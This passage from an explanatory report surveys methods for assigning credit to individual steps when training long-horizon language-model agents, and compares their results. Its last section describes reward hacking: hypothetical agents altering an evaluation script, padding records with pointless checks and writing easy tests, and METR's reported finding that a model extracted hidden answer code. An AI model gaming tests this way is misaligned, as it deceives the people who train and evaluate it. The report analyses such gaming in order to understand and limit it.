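| λ | Write the data code | Write the model code | Join them and run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.56 | −0.80 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.80 |

At 0.95, most of the blame reaches the data code because it is only two turns back. The weight on later events halves about every 14 turns and falls to 0.6% after 100. In a 2,000-turn attempt, the credit for a decision on day two would depend almost entirely on how the critic's predictions changed over the next few dozen turns.

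### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Developers who already know what progress looks like can add rewards for it, which is known as reward shaping. However, an agent can learn to collect these rewards without ever reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to keep collecting the reward.

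Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that can't cause this. The developer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, a, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If γ is 1 and Φ is the share of the reproduction's rubric that the agent has completed, preparing the data raises Φ from 0 to 0.1 and earns an extra reward of 0.1. Ruining the data again costs the agent that 0.1. Over a whole attempt the intermediate terms cancel, leaving Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ is set to zero whenever an attempt ends, the extra reward adds up to −Φ(start) whatever the agent did. Every policy's average reward shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. The terms cancel in the same way when γ is below 1.

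A flat bonus of 0.1 each time the data passes its tests doesn't cancel, so an agent could earn it repeatedly by breaking the data and fixing it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the developer knows more about the task, any change to the reward other than adding bonuses that cancel or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant may make a worse policy look best.

The same cancellation makes this kind of shaping useless for basic GRPO, which uses only an attempt's total reward. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so their totals shift equally and the comparison removes the shift. An attempt that prepares the data perfectly and then fails scores the same as one that does nothing. Shaping can help methods that learn from individual steps, because information about progress arrives sooner.

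Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with the potential as its first guess of how good each state is. The potential can therefore shorten or lengthen training, depending on how good that guess is. The ideal potential would be V itself, since each step's bonus would then be the change in value, but V isn't known in advance and has to be learned during training.

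### Restarting from intermediate points

A more direct way to estimate the change in value is to go back to the point just before a step, let the policy continue several times, and count the successes. Doing the same from just after the step gives a second success rate, and the difference is the step's credit. If six of eight continuations succeed before the step and two of eight after it, the credit is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. With n continuations at each point, the standard error is

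√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

which comes to about 0.22 here. The step was probably harmful, but a 95% interval runs from roughly −0.9 to −0.1. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 150 continuations at each point. Measuring a step that changes the success rate by only 0.05 would take many more, perhaps 900 or so at each point for a standard error of 0.02.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to label steps in mathematical solutions without human annotators. A 7-billion-parameter model generated eight continuations from each step, and a program checked their final answers. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that reached the right answer, while a "hard" label marks a step as good if at least one did. The bad step in the example would get a soft label of 0.25, but its hard label would still be good. The researchers used hard labels because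 they were simpler to train on.

They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained a step scorer on them. Reinforcement learning with rewards from this scorer raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a scorer that judged only whole solutions, accuracy rose to 81.8% and 31.3%, about two points lower on each.

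*Math-Shepherd* trains its scorer once, so its labels can become outdated as the policy improves. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) instead runs fresh continuations throughout training, nine from each step, and uses them in place of PPO's critic. It outperformed PPO and GRPO on MATH and GSM8K with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger one, but training on MATH reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger one.

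Kazemnejad and colleagues also used restarts to test the critic. They ran 256 continuations from each step to estimate its value reliably, then checked how often the critic picked the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, it did little better than chance, even though it explained 70% to 90% of the variation in rewards, the usual measure of how well a critic is trained. A critic can learn that attempts usually fail on hard problems and succeed on easy ones without being able to tell a good step from a bad one within a problem.

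### What restarts would cost on the two-week task

Suppose, as before, that the agent needs ten hours for the 80-hour reproduction. A continuation from halfway takes about five hours. Measuring one step to within 0.05 takes 300 continuations, or 1,500 hours of running time, which is far too much to repeat for each of 2,000 turns. Running eight continuations from each of 40 subgoals would be more realistic, but would still use as much computing as 160 complete attempts.

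Comparing success rates before and after a step might also reveal very little. If the policy rarely succeeds, a typical result is zero successes in eight continuations both times. Rubric scores would help, because two failed continuations can still get different scores.

Restarting also requires a copy of the situation. This is easy in mathematics, where the state is just the text so far and the model can reread it. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that most other environments can return only to their starting point. For the reproduction, a developer could save the files, installed software and conversation at the end of each experiment. It is harder to restore an experiment that was still running on rented machines, or a website that has since changed. If the agent has emailed the paper's authors, the developer can't undo that. When the restored situation differs from the original, the success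 rate may change for reasons unrelated to the step.

### Finding comparisons in existing attempts

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes GiGPO, which avoids extra continuations by comparing steps taken from states that several attempts happened to reach. The policy attempts each task eight times, and a program groups all the steps taken from identical states. Each step's score is the discounted reward that followed it, and its step-level credit is that score minus the group's average. Training adds this credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

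One of their examples comes from WebShop. An agent on a page of search results clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. In another attempt, the agent clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the item. With a discount of 0.95 per step and no division by the standard deviation, the credit works out like this:

| Click on the results page | Discounted reward | Step credit | Attempt credit | Total |
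|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right item | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| Wrong item | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

The right click gets only slightly more credit than the wrong one because the agent recovered quickly from its mistake. A larger group of attempts could correct this. If most of them clicked the right item first, the average would be higher and the wrong click's step credit would be negative.

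The grouping adds only about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. It works well on household tasks in ALFWorld because states often recur there, and fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one step. If no state recurs, the step credit is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO.

Comparing attempts at matching states can also mislead, because two agents may see the same page after doing different things, and the rest of the task may be easier for one of them. In *SHADOW*, Liu, Lu and Yang (2026) try to avoid misleading comparisons by also checking how the states change from one step to the next.

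BEACON, the method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), relies less on coincidence because it compares attempts that reached the same milestone. It uses a program to detect milestones, such as picking up the right object, and cuts each attempt into segments at those points. An action k steps before a completed milestone earns 0.95ᵏ times a fixed reward. The action's segment credit is this amount minus the average reward per step in that segment across all attempts that reached the milestone. Actions after the last milestone in a failed attempt earn nothing. As in GiGPO, training adds the segment credit to the advantage for the whole attempt.

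This recovers a lot of information that GRPO discards. On ALFWorld, 39% to 47% of attempts during GRPO training completed at least one milestone and then failed, so they earned the same reward as attempts that achieved nothing. It also matters where the attempts are cut. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with BEACON succeeded on 91.4% of tasks, but on only 74.2% when Wang and colleagues cut the attempts at random points instead of at milestones. When the detector missed half the milestones, the model succeeded on 82.8%.

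BEACON's bonuses aren't potential-based, since a failed attempt keeps the bonuses it earned. When Wang and colleagues removed the whole-attempt advantage and kept only the segment credit, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%. They explain that training can then reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. On WebShop, where milestones correlate more closely with success, success fell only from 75.6% to 67.9%.

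The method assumes that how an agent reaches a milestone hardly matters. That is reasonable for picking up a cup, but in the reproduction, two agents can both finish cleaning the data even if one has made a mistake that nobody detects until day nine. Segment credit would favour whichever agent finished sooner. Ten extra turns of checking the data would reduce the reward for every earlier action in the segment by 40%, and the benefit of those checks would appear only in the credit for the whole attempt.

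GiGPO gives its two kinds of credit fixed weights. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), published in September, introduces GACA, which varies the weights according to how surprising each response was. It measures surprise by the average of −log probability over the response's tokens, and divides by the average for the attempt to get a score c. The credit is then

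(1 − w) · A_attempt + w · A_step, where w = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

A response of average surprise gets 75% of its credit from the step comparison, and one at least twice as surprising gets all its credit from that comparison. The reasoning is that a choice is more likely to have mattered when the policy was unsure. But unusual wording can also make a response surprising, even if the action is routine.

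The controls support the idea. On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 96.9% with GACA and 93.1% with the best fixed weights. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt lowered GACA's score to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps got which weights. However, the main result comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run per model size. For the smaller model on ALFWorld, the score after 150 updates was 92.2%.

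### A critic that learns from success

Comparing attempts in these ways requires repeated states or detectable milestones, whereas a critic can make a prediction at any point. In *From Outcomes to Steps* (October 2026), Liu, Kai and colleagues tried to make critics more reliable. They first tested ordinary PPO critics on ALFWorld and WebShop, where tasks have a few dozen steps at most. They sampled several actions from the same point, continued each one several times, and compared the results with the critic's ranking. The ranking got worse the further a decision was from the end of the task, until it was close to chance.

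The SCALE method gives the critic a second output, the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed. If an action raises this probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the action gets +0.2 credit, plus a share of later changes as in GAE. When success at the end is the only reward and there is no discounting, this probability equals the expected reward, so any improvement must come from how the critic learns it and how training uses it. SCALE trains the second output directly on whether each attempt succeeded, and ignores discounting.

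SCALE also limits how much this output affects the policy. It multiplies two measures of the critic's accuracy to set the weight of success-based credit. Each measure is zero if the critic does no better than always predicting the average success rate. If both are 0.4, success-based credit gets 16% of its full weight. This precaution is sensible, but the weight may stay near zero when almost every attempt fails, because the critic has few successes to learn from.

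Liu and colleagues tested variants on AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B:

| Variant | Average success over four attempts |
|---|---|
| Full method | 49.1% |
| No adjustment for reliability | 45.8% |
| Predicts success but doesn't use it for credit | 44.0% |
| No prediction of success | 39.9% |
| Credit only from the immediate change in predicted success | 31.1% |
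| Ordinary PPO | 26.7% |

Looking only one step ahead was worse than using no success-based credit. This is consistent with bias, since errors in single predictions can be larger than the differences between actions. The table also shows that the method scored 13 points higher than ordinary PPO even without its prediction of success, although the two should then be close to the same. More than half of the total gain may therefore come from some other difference in the training setup.

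### Results on short tasks

These success rates are for Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. The figures for PPO, GRPO and GiGPO come from Feng and colleagues, and the others come from the papers that introduced those methods.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
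| BEACON | 91.4% | 94.5% | 75.6% | 79.7% |
| SCALE | 93.4% | 97.4% | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

PPO's critic gives credit to individual steps, yet PPO did much worse than GRPO with the smaller model and only slightly better with the larger one. The last four methods in the table all beat GRPO by a wide margin, but the differences among them are much less certain. In GACA's own setup, training with credit only for whole attempts reached 85.9% on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 13 points above the published GRPO figure. That gap is as large as GiGPO's gain over GRPO, so differences in training length, checkpoint selection and other settings could easily explain the order of the last four rows. BEACON's figures also come from a single training run evaluated on 128 tasks, so its 91.4% has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

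The tasks are also very short. ALFWorld attempts stop after 30 or 50 steps, depending on the study, and WebShop attempts usually stop after 15. SCALE's agent needed about seven steps on WebShop. BEACON's most striking result is 92.9% on "long" ALFWorld tasks, compared with 53.5% for GRPO, but "long" there means that the shortest solution takes more than seven steps. Every method's score on long tasks is also identical to its score on tasks that involve two objects, so the result may reflect the type of task as much as its length. By comparison, *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns, and KLong's runs averaged 733 after imitation.

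Developers can run many attempts quickly when tasks are short. BEACON's training used 128 attempts per update for 150 updates, or 19,200 attempts, in about ten hours on eight graphics processors. The same number of attempts at the two-week reproduction would take 22 years of running time if each took ten hours. A developer could run many at once, but would still have to pay for all of them.

Exact matches between states would also become rare. After a few hundred turns, two agents will have different files, notes and half-finished experiments, even if they are doing equally well. Feng and colleagues suggest grouping similar states instead of identical ones. But two project folders can differ only in the line of code that splits the data, and grouping them would hide the decision that most needs credit.

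## Can a model tell which steps in a long record mattered?

When attempts rarely pass through the same situation, developers can instead have a model read the record of each attempt and score its steps. The scores can be used as rewards or as weights on the advantage that GRPO gives to the whole attempt.

The model can score a step before or after the result is known. Beforehand, it can only predict whether the step will help. Afterward, it can trace a wrong number on day nine back to a choice on day two, but it may also give a sensible choice a low score just because the result was bad.

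The scorer can be a model trained on many labelled steps or an ordinary language model with a prompt. A trained scorer needs labels and can go out of date as the agent changes. A prompted one needs no labels, but it has had no specific training in how this kind of task usually goes wrong.

### Predicting success after each step

An agent's actions often aren't clearly right or wrong, so in *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to predict, after each action, how likely the agent is to succeed. This scorer reads the task, the history so far and the action, but nothing that happens later. M_t is its prediction after step t.

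The labels come from 16 complete attempts at each task. For every step except the last, the label is

Q̂_t = M_{t−1} + Â_t

where Â_t is the generalised advantage estimate, with the scorer acting as the critic. The label for the last step is the actual final reward. Training then reduces the average of

½ (M_t − Q̂_t)² + [(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²

The ½ term penalises errors in the predicted chance of success, and the term in square brackets penalises errors in how that chance changes from one step to the next. Suppose the labels for two successive steps are 0.40 and 0.55. One scorer predicts 0.50 and 0.65, while another predicts 0.50 and 0.45. Both are off by 0.10 at each step, so the ½ term is the same for both. But the second scorer's predictions fall when they should rise, which wrongly implies that the step did harm, and the bracketed term adds a penalty of 0.04 for this.

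Xi and colleagues mainly used the scorer to guide a search while the agent worked. In the largest version, the agent continued eight partial attempts at once, tried eight actions from each and kept the eight results with the highest scores. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter agent with three kinds of scorer:

| What the scorer learned to predict | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
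| Whether a whole attempt succeeded | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| The attempt's final reward, from each step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| The chance of success and how it changes (AgentPRM) | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

BabyAI is a set of grid-world puzzles, and TextCraft asks the agent to craft items using Minecraft recipes. The gains are large on WebShop and TextCraft but negligible on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues also tried labelling steps by restarting from each one, as *Math-Shepherd* does. This used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and the resulting scorers guided the search slightly less well.

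The attempts lasted at most 6 turns on WebShop and 20 on the other tasks. The search also needs copies of partly finished attempts, so it faces the same obstacles as restarting.

There is less evidence that the step scores help assign credit. When Xi and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, the agents improved more steadily with AgentPRM than with the other scorers. But they used only AgentPRM's prediction at the final step, as a reward for the whole attempt. The experiment therefore shows that AgentPRM is useful for scoring finished attempts, but it didn't test whether the step scores divide credit well.

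They also found that actions in successful attempts scored higher than actions in failed ones. A scorer that only recognised easy tasks could produce the same pattern, a weakness that Kazemnejad and colleagues found in critics.

### Scoring with the result in hand

Hindsight credit assignment, an idea from 2019, compares how often the agent takes an action in general with how often it took that action in attempts that succeeded. For a state s and an action a, the ratio is

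ρ = h(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

where π is the policy's usual probability of taking the action and h is the probability that it took the action, given that it later succeeded. With a pass-or-fail reward, Bayes' rule makes this ratio equal to Q(s, a) / V(s).

In the earlier example, the agent succeeds 30% of the time from the start of day two, and 50% of the time if it follows the appendix when splitting the data. Suppose it follows the appendix in 40% of attempts. Then 20% of all attempts follow the appendix and succeed, which is two-thirds of the successes. The ratio of the appendix's share of successes to its share of all attempts is 0.67 / 0.40, or about 1.67, the same as 0.50 / 0.30. An action with a ratio above 1 deserves extra credit.

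The practical difficulty lies in estimating h, as *GraphHCA* (2026) points out. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate it with the agent's own model. Their method, HCAPO, puts the successful final result into the prompt along with the state before an action, then computes how probable the model finds the action that the agent took. For an action of n tokens, the score is

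p_t = exp( (1 / 5n) · Σ_j log P(token j | earlier tokens, state, successful result) )

The 5 pulls the scores closer together. HCAPO then divides p_t by its average over the attempt and keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. This ratio stands in for ρ in the value of the step:

Q_t = ρ_t · 0.95^(T−t) · R

where T is the last step and R the final reward. HCAPO compares Q_t with the group's average, divides the difference by the standard deviation and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. In a successful attempt, it sets any negative addition to zero.

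With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Its lead over methods that give credit to individual steps is much less clear. Tan and colleagues compare it with a version of GiGPO that reached 90.8% and 72.8%, but the version in the earlier table beat HCAPO on WebShop with 75.2%. The scoring took only 8.3% of the training time because the model doesn't have to write anything.

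It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the model's hindsight. Raising the weight of the added term from 0 to 1 increased a smaller model's ALFWorld score from 72.8% to 87.0%, but that term also includes a discount of 0.95 per step, which favours quick successes regardless of how the model rates each action. The discount could also help explain why agents trained with HCAPO needed about 5.8 steps on WebShop, versus 7.8 with GRPO.

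HCAPO's ratio also differs from the one in the theory. Suppose an attempt consists of two actions, each one token long. The policy takes the routine action with probability 0.9 whether or not it knows the result, so the true ratio is 1. It takes the important action with probability 0.3 normally and 0.6 when it knows the attempt succeeded, so the true ratio is 2. HCAPO's formula gives about 1.04 for the routine action and 0.96 for the important one, because it measures how predictable each action is in hindsight instead of how much knowing the result changes its probability.

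Tan and colleagues noticed that the model also undervalued some early preparation. It readily recognised "clean the object" as useful but sometimes gave lower scores to going to the right place or opening a cupboard. They therefore averaged each step's value with the next step's, which raised ALFWorld success from 91.4% to 96.9% with the larger model and from 87.0% to 87.2% with the smaller one. Averaging helps when the benefit appears one step later, but in the reproduction, the benefit of preparing the data may appear more than a thousand turns later. With a discount of 0.95 per step, a step taken 100 turns before the end receives less than 1% of the final reward.

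The formula also makes HCAPO's hindsight scores useless for explaining failures, because if R is zero, Q_t is zero for every step, whatever score the model gave it.

### Credit from the agent's own summaries

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit using the summaries an agent writes during a long task. Whenever the context reaches 16,384 tokens, the agent writes a summary and continues from it. On the summary's last line, it lists the turns it considers decisive, usually two to five. It lists decisive turns again after giving its final answer, without knowing whether that answer was right.

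If every cited turn earned extra credit, the agent could learn to cite them all. A program therefore compares the citations across 16 attempts at the same question. It treats two visits as the same action if they open the same page, and two searches as the same if they return mostly the same documents. When each search returns ten documents, they have to share at least eight. The advantage of a turn is then

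A_t = w_t · A

where A is the GRPO advantage for the whole attempt and w_t depends on who cited a matching turn:

| Result of this attempt | Attempts that cited a matching turn | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least two successes, no failures | 2.5 |
| Success | Only this attempt | 1.5 |
| Success | At least one failure as well | 1 |
| Failure | At least two failures, no successes | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
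| Failure | Any other combination | 1 |

An ordinary turn that the agent didn't cite keeps a weight of 1. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. A search cited in two successful attempts and no failed ones gets +4.33, while one cited only in failed attempts gets −0.87 early in training.

Self-Credit multiplies advantages by positive weights, which can change their size but not their sign. Training therefore still makes a wasted experiment in a successful attempt more likely and a good decision in a failed attempt less likely.

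Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches through a fixed collection of documents. Their agents took nearly 40 turns on average. The table shows accuracy for two sizes of Qwen3:

| Training | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| GRPO with summaries but no citations | 32.1% | 36.9% |
| ECHO, which keeps and credits selected turns | 32.1% | 41.4% |
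| Self-Credit without comparing attempts | 28.9% | 41.0% |
| Self-Credit with random citations | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 47.0% |

The test has only 83 questions, so the larger model's lead over ECHO is about five questions. The variants are more informative. Without the comparison across attempts, the smaller model did worse than one that wrote summaries and cited nothing. This fits a finding that Chen and colleagues highlight in their survey, that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside evidence. Here the results of the other attempts provide that evidence. The agent's citations also mattered, since replacing them with random ones lowered scores by about 8 points at both model sizes.

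Yin and colleagues also checked whether the citations matched the searches that found the answer. Each question comes with a list of documents that contain the answer, so a program can identify those searches. The larger model's citations had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.43 for citing every turn and 0.33 for citing turns at random. The agent's citations clearly give some indication of which searches mattered. However, a search that found the answer didn't necessarily change the outcome, because the agent might have found the same document later.

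The method also assumes that turns contribute independently to the result. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, since an agent usually opens a page because an earlier search found it. The assumption would be much less accurate for the reproduction, where choosing the right data helps little if the code processes it wrongly.

### DeepSeek's objections to step scorers

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave up on step scorers when it trained its reasoning model R1. In its January 2025 report, the company explained that steps are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and that the model being trained can learn to exploit the scorer.

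Steps are easier to define for agents than for written reasoning, because an agent's turn ends when the environment replies. But a turn can still be too large a unit for assigning credit. On BrowseComp-Plus, the agent could make up to five tool calls in one turn, and all of them would receive the same credit.

AgentPRM partly addresses the difficulty of judging steps. It learns from final results to predict success rather than correctness, so nobody has to decide whether a click was "right". This gives the scorer a clear target, but its accuracy on attempts of hundreds of turns is untested.

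Later work has done least to answer the objection about exploitation. Self-Credit's comparisons remove the benefit of one form of exploitation, which is citing every turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes another partial defence, PURE, which values a step by the lowest score still to come instead of the sum of the scores. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the sum is 2.0 and the minimum is 0.2. Adding five safe but pointless steps at 0.9 each raises the sum to 6.5 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. An agent therefore can't make up for a bad step by adding good ones, provided the scorer gives the bad step a low score.

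### When credit identifies a cause

A step can get a high score because it caused success or only because it often comes before success. *From Reasoning to Agentic* defines the causal effect of a step as the difference in average reward between the action the agent took and a stated alternative, when both start from the same state and continue in the same way. A developer can measure this by restarting from that state with each action, but the result applies only to that alternative and that way of continuing.

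Restoring the files and programs may not be enough, because the model's internal state can also differ slightly when it rereads its own text. The survey recommends repeating supposedly identical continuations to see how much the results vary.

Records of past attempts can be used to identify an action's effect without restarts if agents took each of the two actions being compared in the same state and no hidden factor influenced both their choice and the result. Scores from critics, step scorers and prompted judges, including those in AgentPRM and HCAPO, are only predictions until somebody checks them against real continuations. Self-Credit uses real results, but it compares attempts whose earlier steps differ, so it doesn't meet the conditions for identifying an effect either.

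When a record is incomplete, it may be impossible to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives an abstract example of this, which also works for the reproduction. Suppose a server supplies an old or a new version of the dataset, equally often. The agent sees which version it has, but the saved record leaves this out. It follows the appendix with the new version and the main text with the old one, and every attempt succeeds. Two different worlds fit these records:

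| Hidden version | Agent's choice | Result | Result of the other choice in world A | Result of the other choice in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Appendix | Success | Failure | Success |
| Old | Main text | Success | Success | Failure |

In world A, following the appendix would always succeed and following the main text would succeed half the time, so choosing the appendix has an effect of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. In world B, the appendix would succeed half the time and the main text always would, so the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The records are identical in both worlds, so reading more of them would not help a model determine whether training should encourage or discourage the choice. Restoring both versions and forcing the other choice would settle the question after a few runs.

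Recording everything the agent saw would prevent this problem. A language model's choice depends only on what it sees and on random sampling, so a complete record would leave no hidden reason for the choice. Developers could then compare different choices that followed identical records, though these would be rare.

Few methods address the problem directly. Of the 42 methods the survey examines closely, 32 respond to the lack of reliable checks on intermediate steps, but only 10 respond to information missing from the record.

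Another approach is to delete a step and see what changes. SPRO, which the survey also covers, removes one step from a written solution and measures how much this lowers the chance of a correct answer. This makes sense in mathematics, where the solution consists only of text. It makes less sense for an agent whose steps have effects outside the record, because deleting a download from the record leaves the downloaded file on the disk.

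### Tracing a failure from day nine to day one

Suppose the agent downloads the wrong version of the dataset on day one. On day nine it gets an accuracy of 71%, while the paper reports 78%, and the attempt fails. If the agent printed the number of rows, a model reading the record might detect that the dataset has 48,000 rows while the paper describes 50,000. That is a valuable lead that a person could take hours to find.

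But the record doesn't show what would have happened with the right data. A bug in the evaluation code might also have lowered the accuracy, in which case the attempt would have failed anyway. If the agent never printed the number of rows, the record may contain no sign of the mistake.

None of the three methods is likely to assign the blame to the right step. AgentPRM would lower its prediction on day one only if it had learned from similar failures. Otherwise, the drop would probably come on day nine. HCAPO's hindsight adds nothing when the reward is zero. Self-Credit would depend on the agent citing the download as decisive, but the download probably seemed routine at the time.

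A prompted model given the full record and the final result could at least list the steps that might have caused a failure, and restarts could then test them. If the suspected step was the choice of dataset on day one, a developer would restore the state from that day, switch the dataset and let the agent continue four times, then do four more runs with the original dataset. At ten hours each, the eight runs take 80 hours. If all four runs with the new dataset succeed and all four with the original fail, the original dataset almost certainly caused the failure, because that split would happen by chance only once in 70 times. If only three runs with the new dataset succeed and all four with the original fail, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 14. A few restarts can therefore confirm a mistake that ruins the whole run, but can't detect one with a small effect.

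A quicker test is to put the right data into the finished project and run the code again, which might take an hour instead of 80. This keeps all the later decisions fixed, so it could underestimate the benefit of the right data if the agent chose its settings to suit the wrong data. But if the accuracy rises to 78%, the developer hardly needs the restarts.

Testing every verdict this way would take too much running time, but a random sample could show how far to trust the model. The sample could include 50 steps that the model labelled as causes of failure, each with four continuations from the original action and four from an alternative. If each continuation takes five hours on average, the sample takes 2,000 hours, or 2.5% of the running time of 8,000 full attempts. The estimated change in success rate has a standard error of up to 0.35 for one step, but about 0.05 for the average over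 all 50. The verdicts are informative if the alternatives raise the success rate by 0.30 on average, but training should probably ignore them if the increase is only 0.02.

The sample should also include steps that the model didn't blame, since a well-chosen alternative might help at almost any step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes a method called InT that already combines the two jobs for written reasoning. The model proposes changes to particular steps, and a step gets credit if changing it alters the outcome.

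Developers can also create failures whose cause they know. They could take a successful attempt at the reproduction, restore its state from day one, swap in the wrong dataset and let the agent continue until it fails. A model would then have to pick out the swap from about 2,000 turns. Repeating this with different mistakes would measure how often the model blames the right turn, and whether it does worse when the damage appears later. Planted mistakes may be easier to find than the agent's own, because the agent's notes from before the swap may not match what it finds afterwards. Developers would therefore still need to support a good score with restarts on real failures.

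## What unwanted behaviour can these training signals reward?

Planted mistakes can be used to test whether a scorer finds honest errors, but not what happens once training makes the agent repeat whatever scores well. The agent can then earn a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. On a long task, this can happen in three different ways.

The agent can cheat on the final result. Suppose its reproduction reaches 71% accuracy and the paper reports 78%. The agent could change the evaluation script to leave out enough of the examples its model gets wrong to raise the figure to 78%. PaperBench reruns the code on a fresh machine as a precaution, but that would produce the same false number.

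Scoring individual steps can also produce steps that merely look useful. If a step scorer gives credit for careful checking, the agent could count the rows of the dataset every few turns and write a paragraph about each count. The attempt would then get a higher reward and take longer, but the result would be no better.

Finally, an agent can act early to influence a later grade. Suppose the grade on day ten depends partly on whether the code passes tests that the agent wrote on day one. The agent could raise that grade by writing very easy tests. Every test could be correct, and the code could pass them all, so a person who reviewed only the tests or only the code might find nothing wrong.

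Accurate credit assignment doesn't prevent this last failure and may make it worse. The easy tests caused the high grade, so a method that traces the grade to its cause will reinforce writing easy tests.

### How much cheating changes measured ability

Cheating is now common enough to make some measurements of ability nearly useless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

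| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The interval in the middle row is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

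Each way of counting cheating assumes something different about how the model would have done honestly. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if those attempts are excluded. The 60% figure is accurate only if the model would have honestly solved the five tasks it cheated on at the same rate as the others. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, 60% is too high.

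METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It also noted that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

Undetected cheating harms training in the same way as a grader's other false passes. As tasks get longer, it tends to make up a larger share of the rewarded attempts, because honest success becomes rarer while a bug in the grader may stay just as easy to exploit.

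### The case for supervising the process

One response is to build systems from steps that people can understand and to supervise those steps directly, instead of training the whole system on its final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought argued for this in 2022.

Their first reason is that many important tasks, such as forecasting thirty years ahead, have no outcome to train on. People already trust some work because of how it was done. For example, engineers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to learn from, but they expected it to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan.

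The second reason is that a sufficiently capable system will find ways to make an outcome look good when it isn't. If tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to raise the score, training on the score will eventually favour it. A system has fewer opportunities to do this if people understand the job each of its parts does.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also saw why developers might abandon the approach. If a developer starts with separate parts and then trains them together on one overall measure, the overall result improves, but the parts stop making sense individually. In the reproduction, the agent that cleans the data might start using a file format that only the coding agent can read. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced earlier structured systems.

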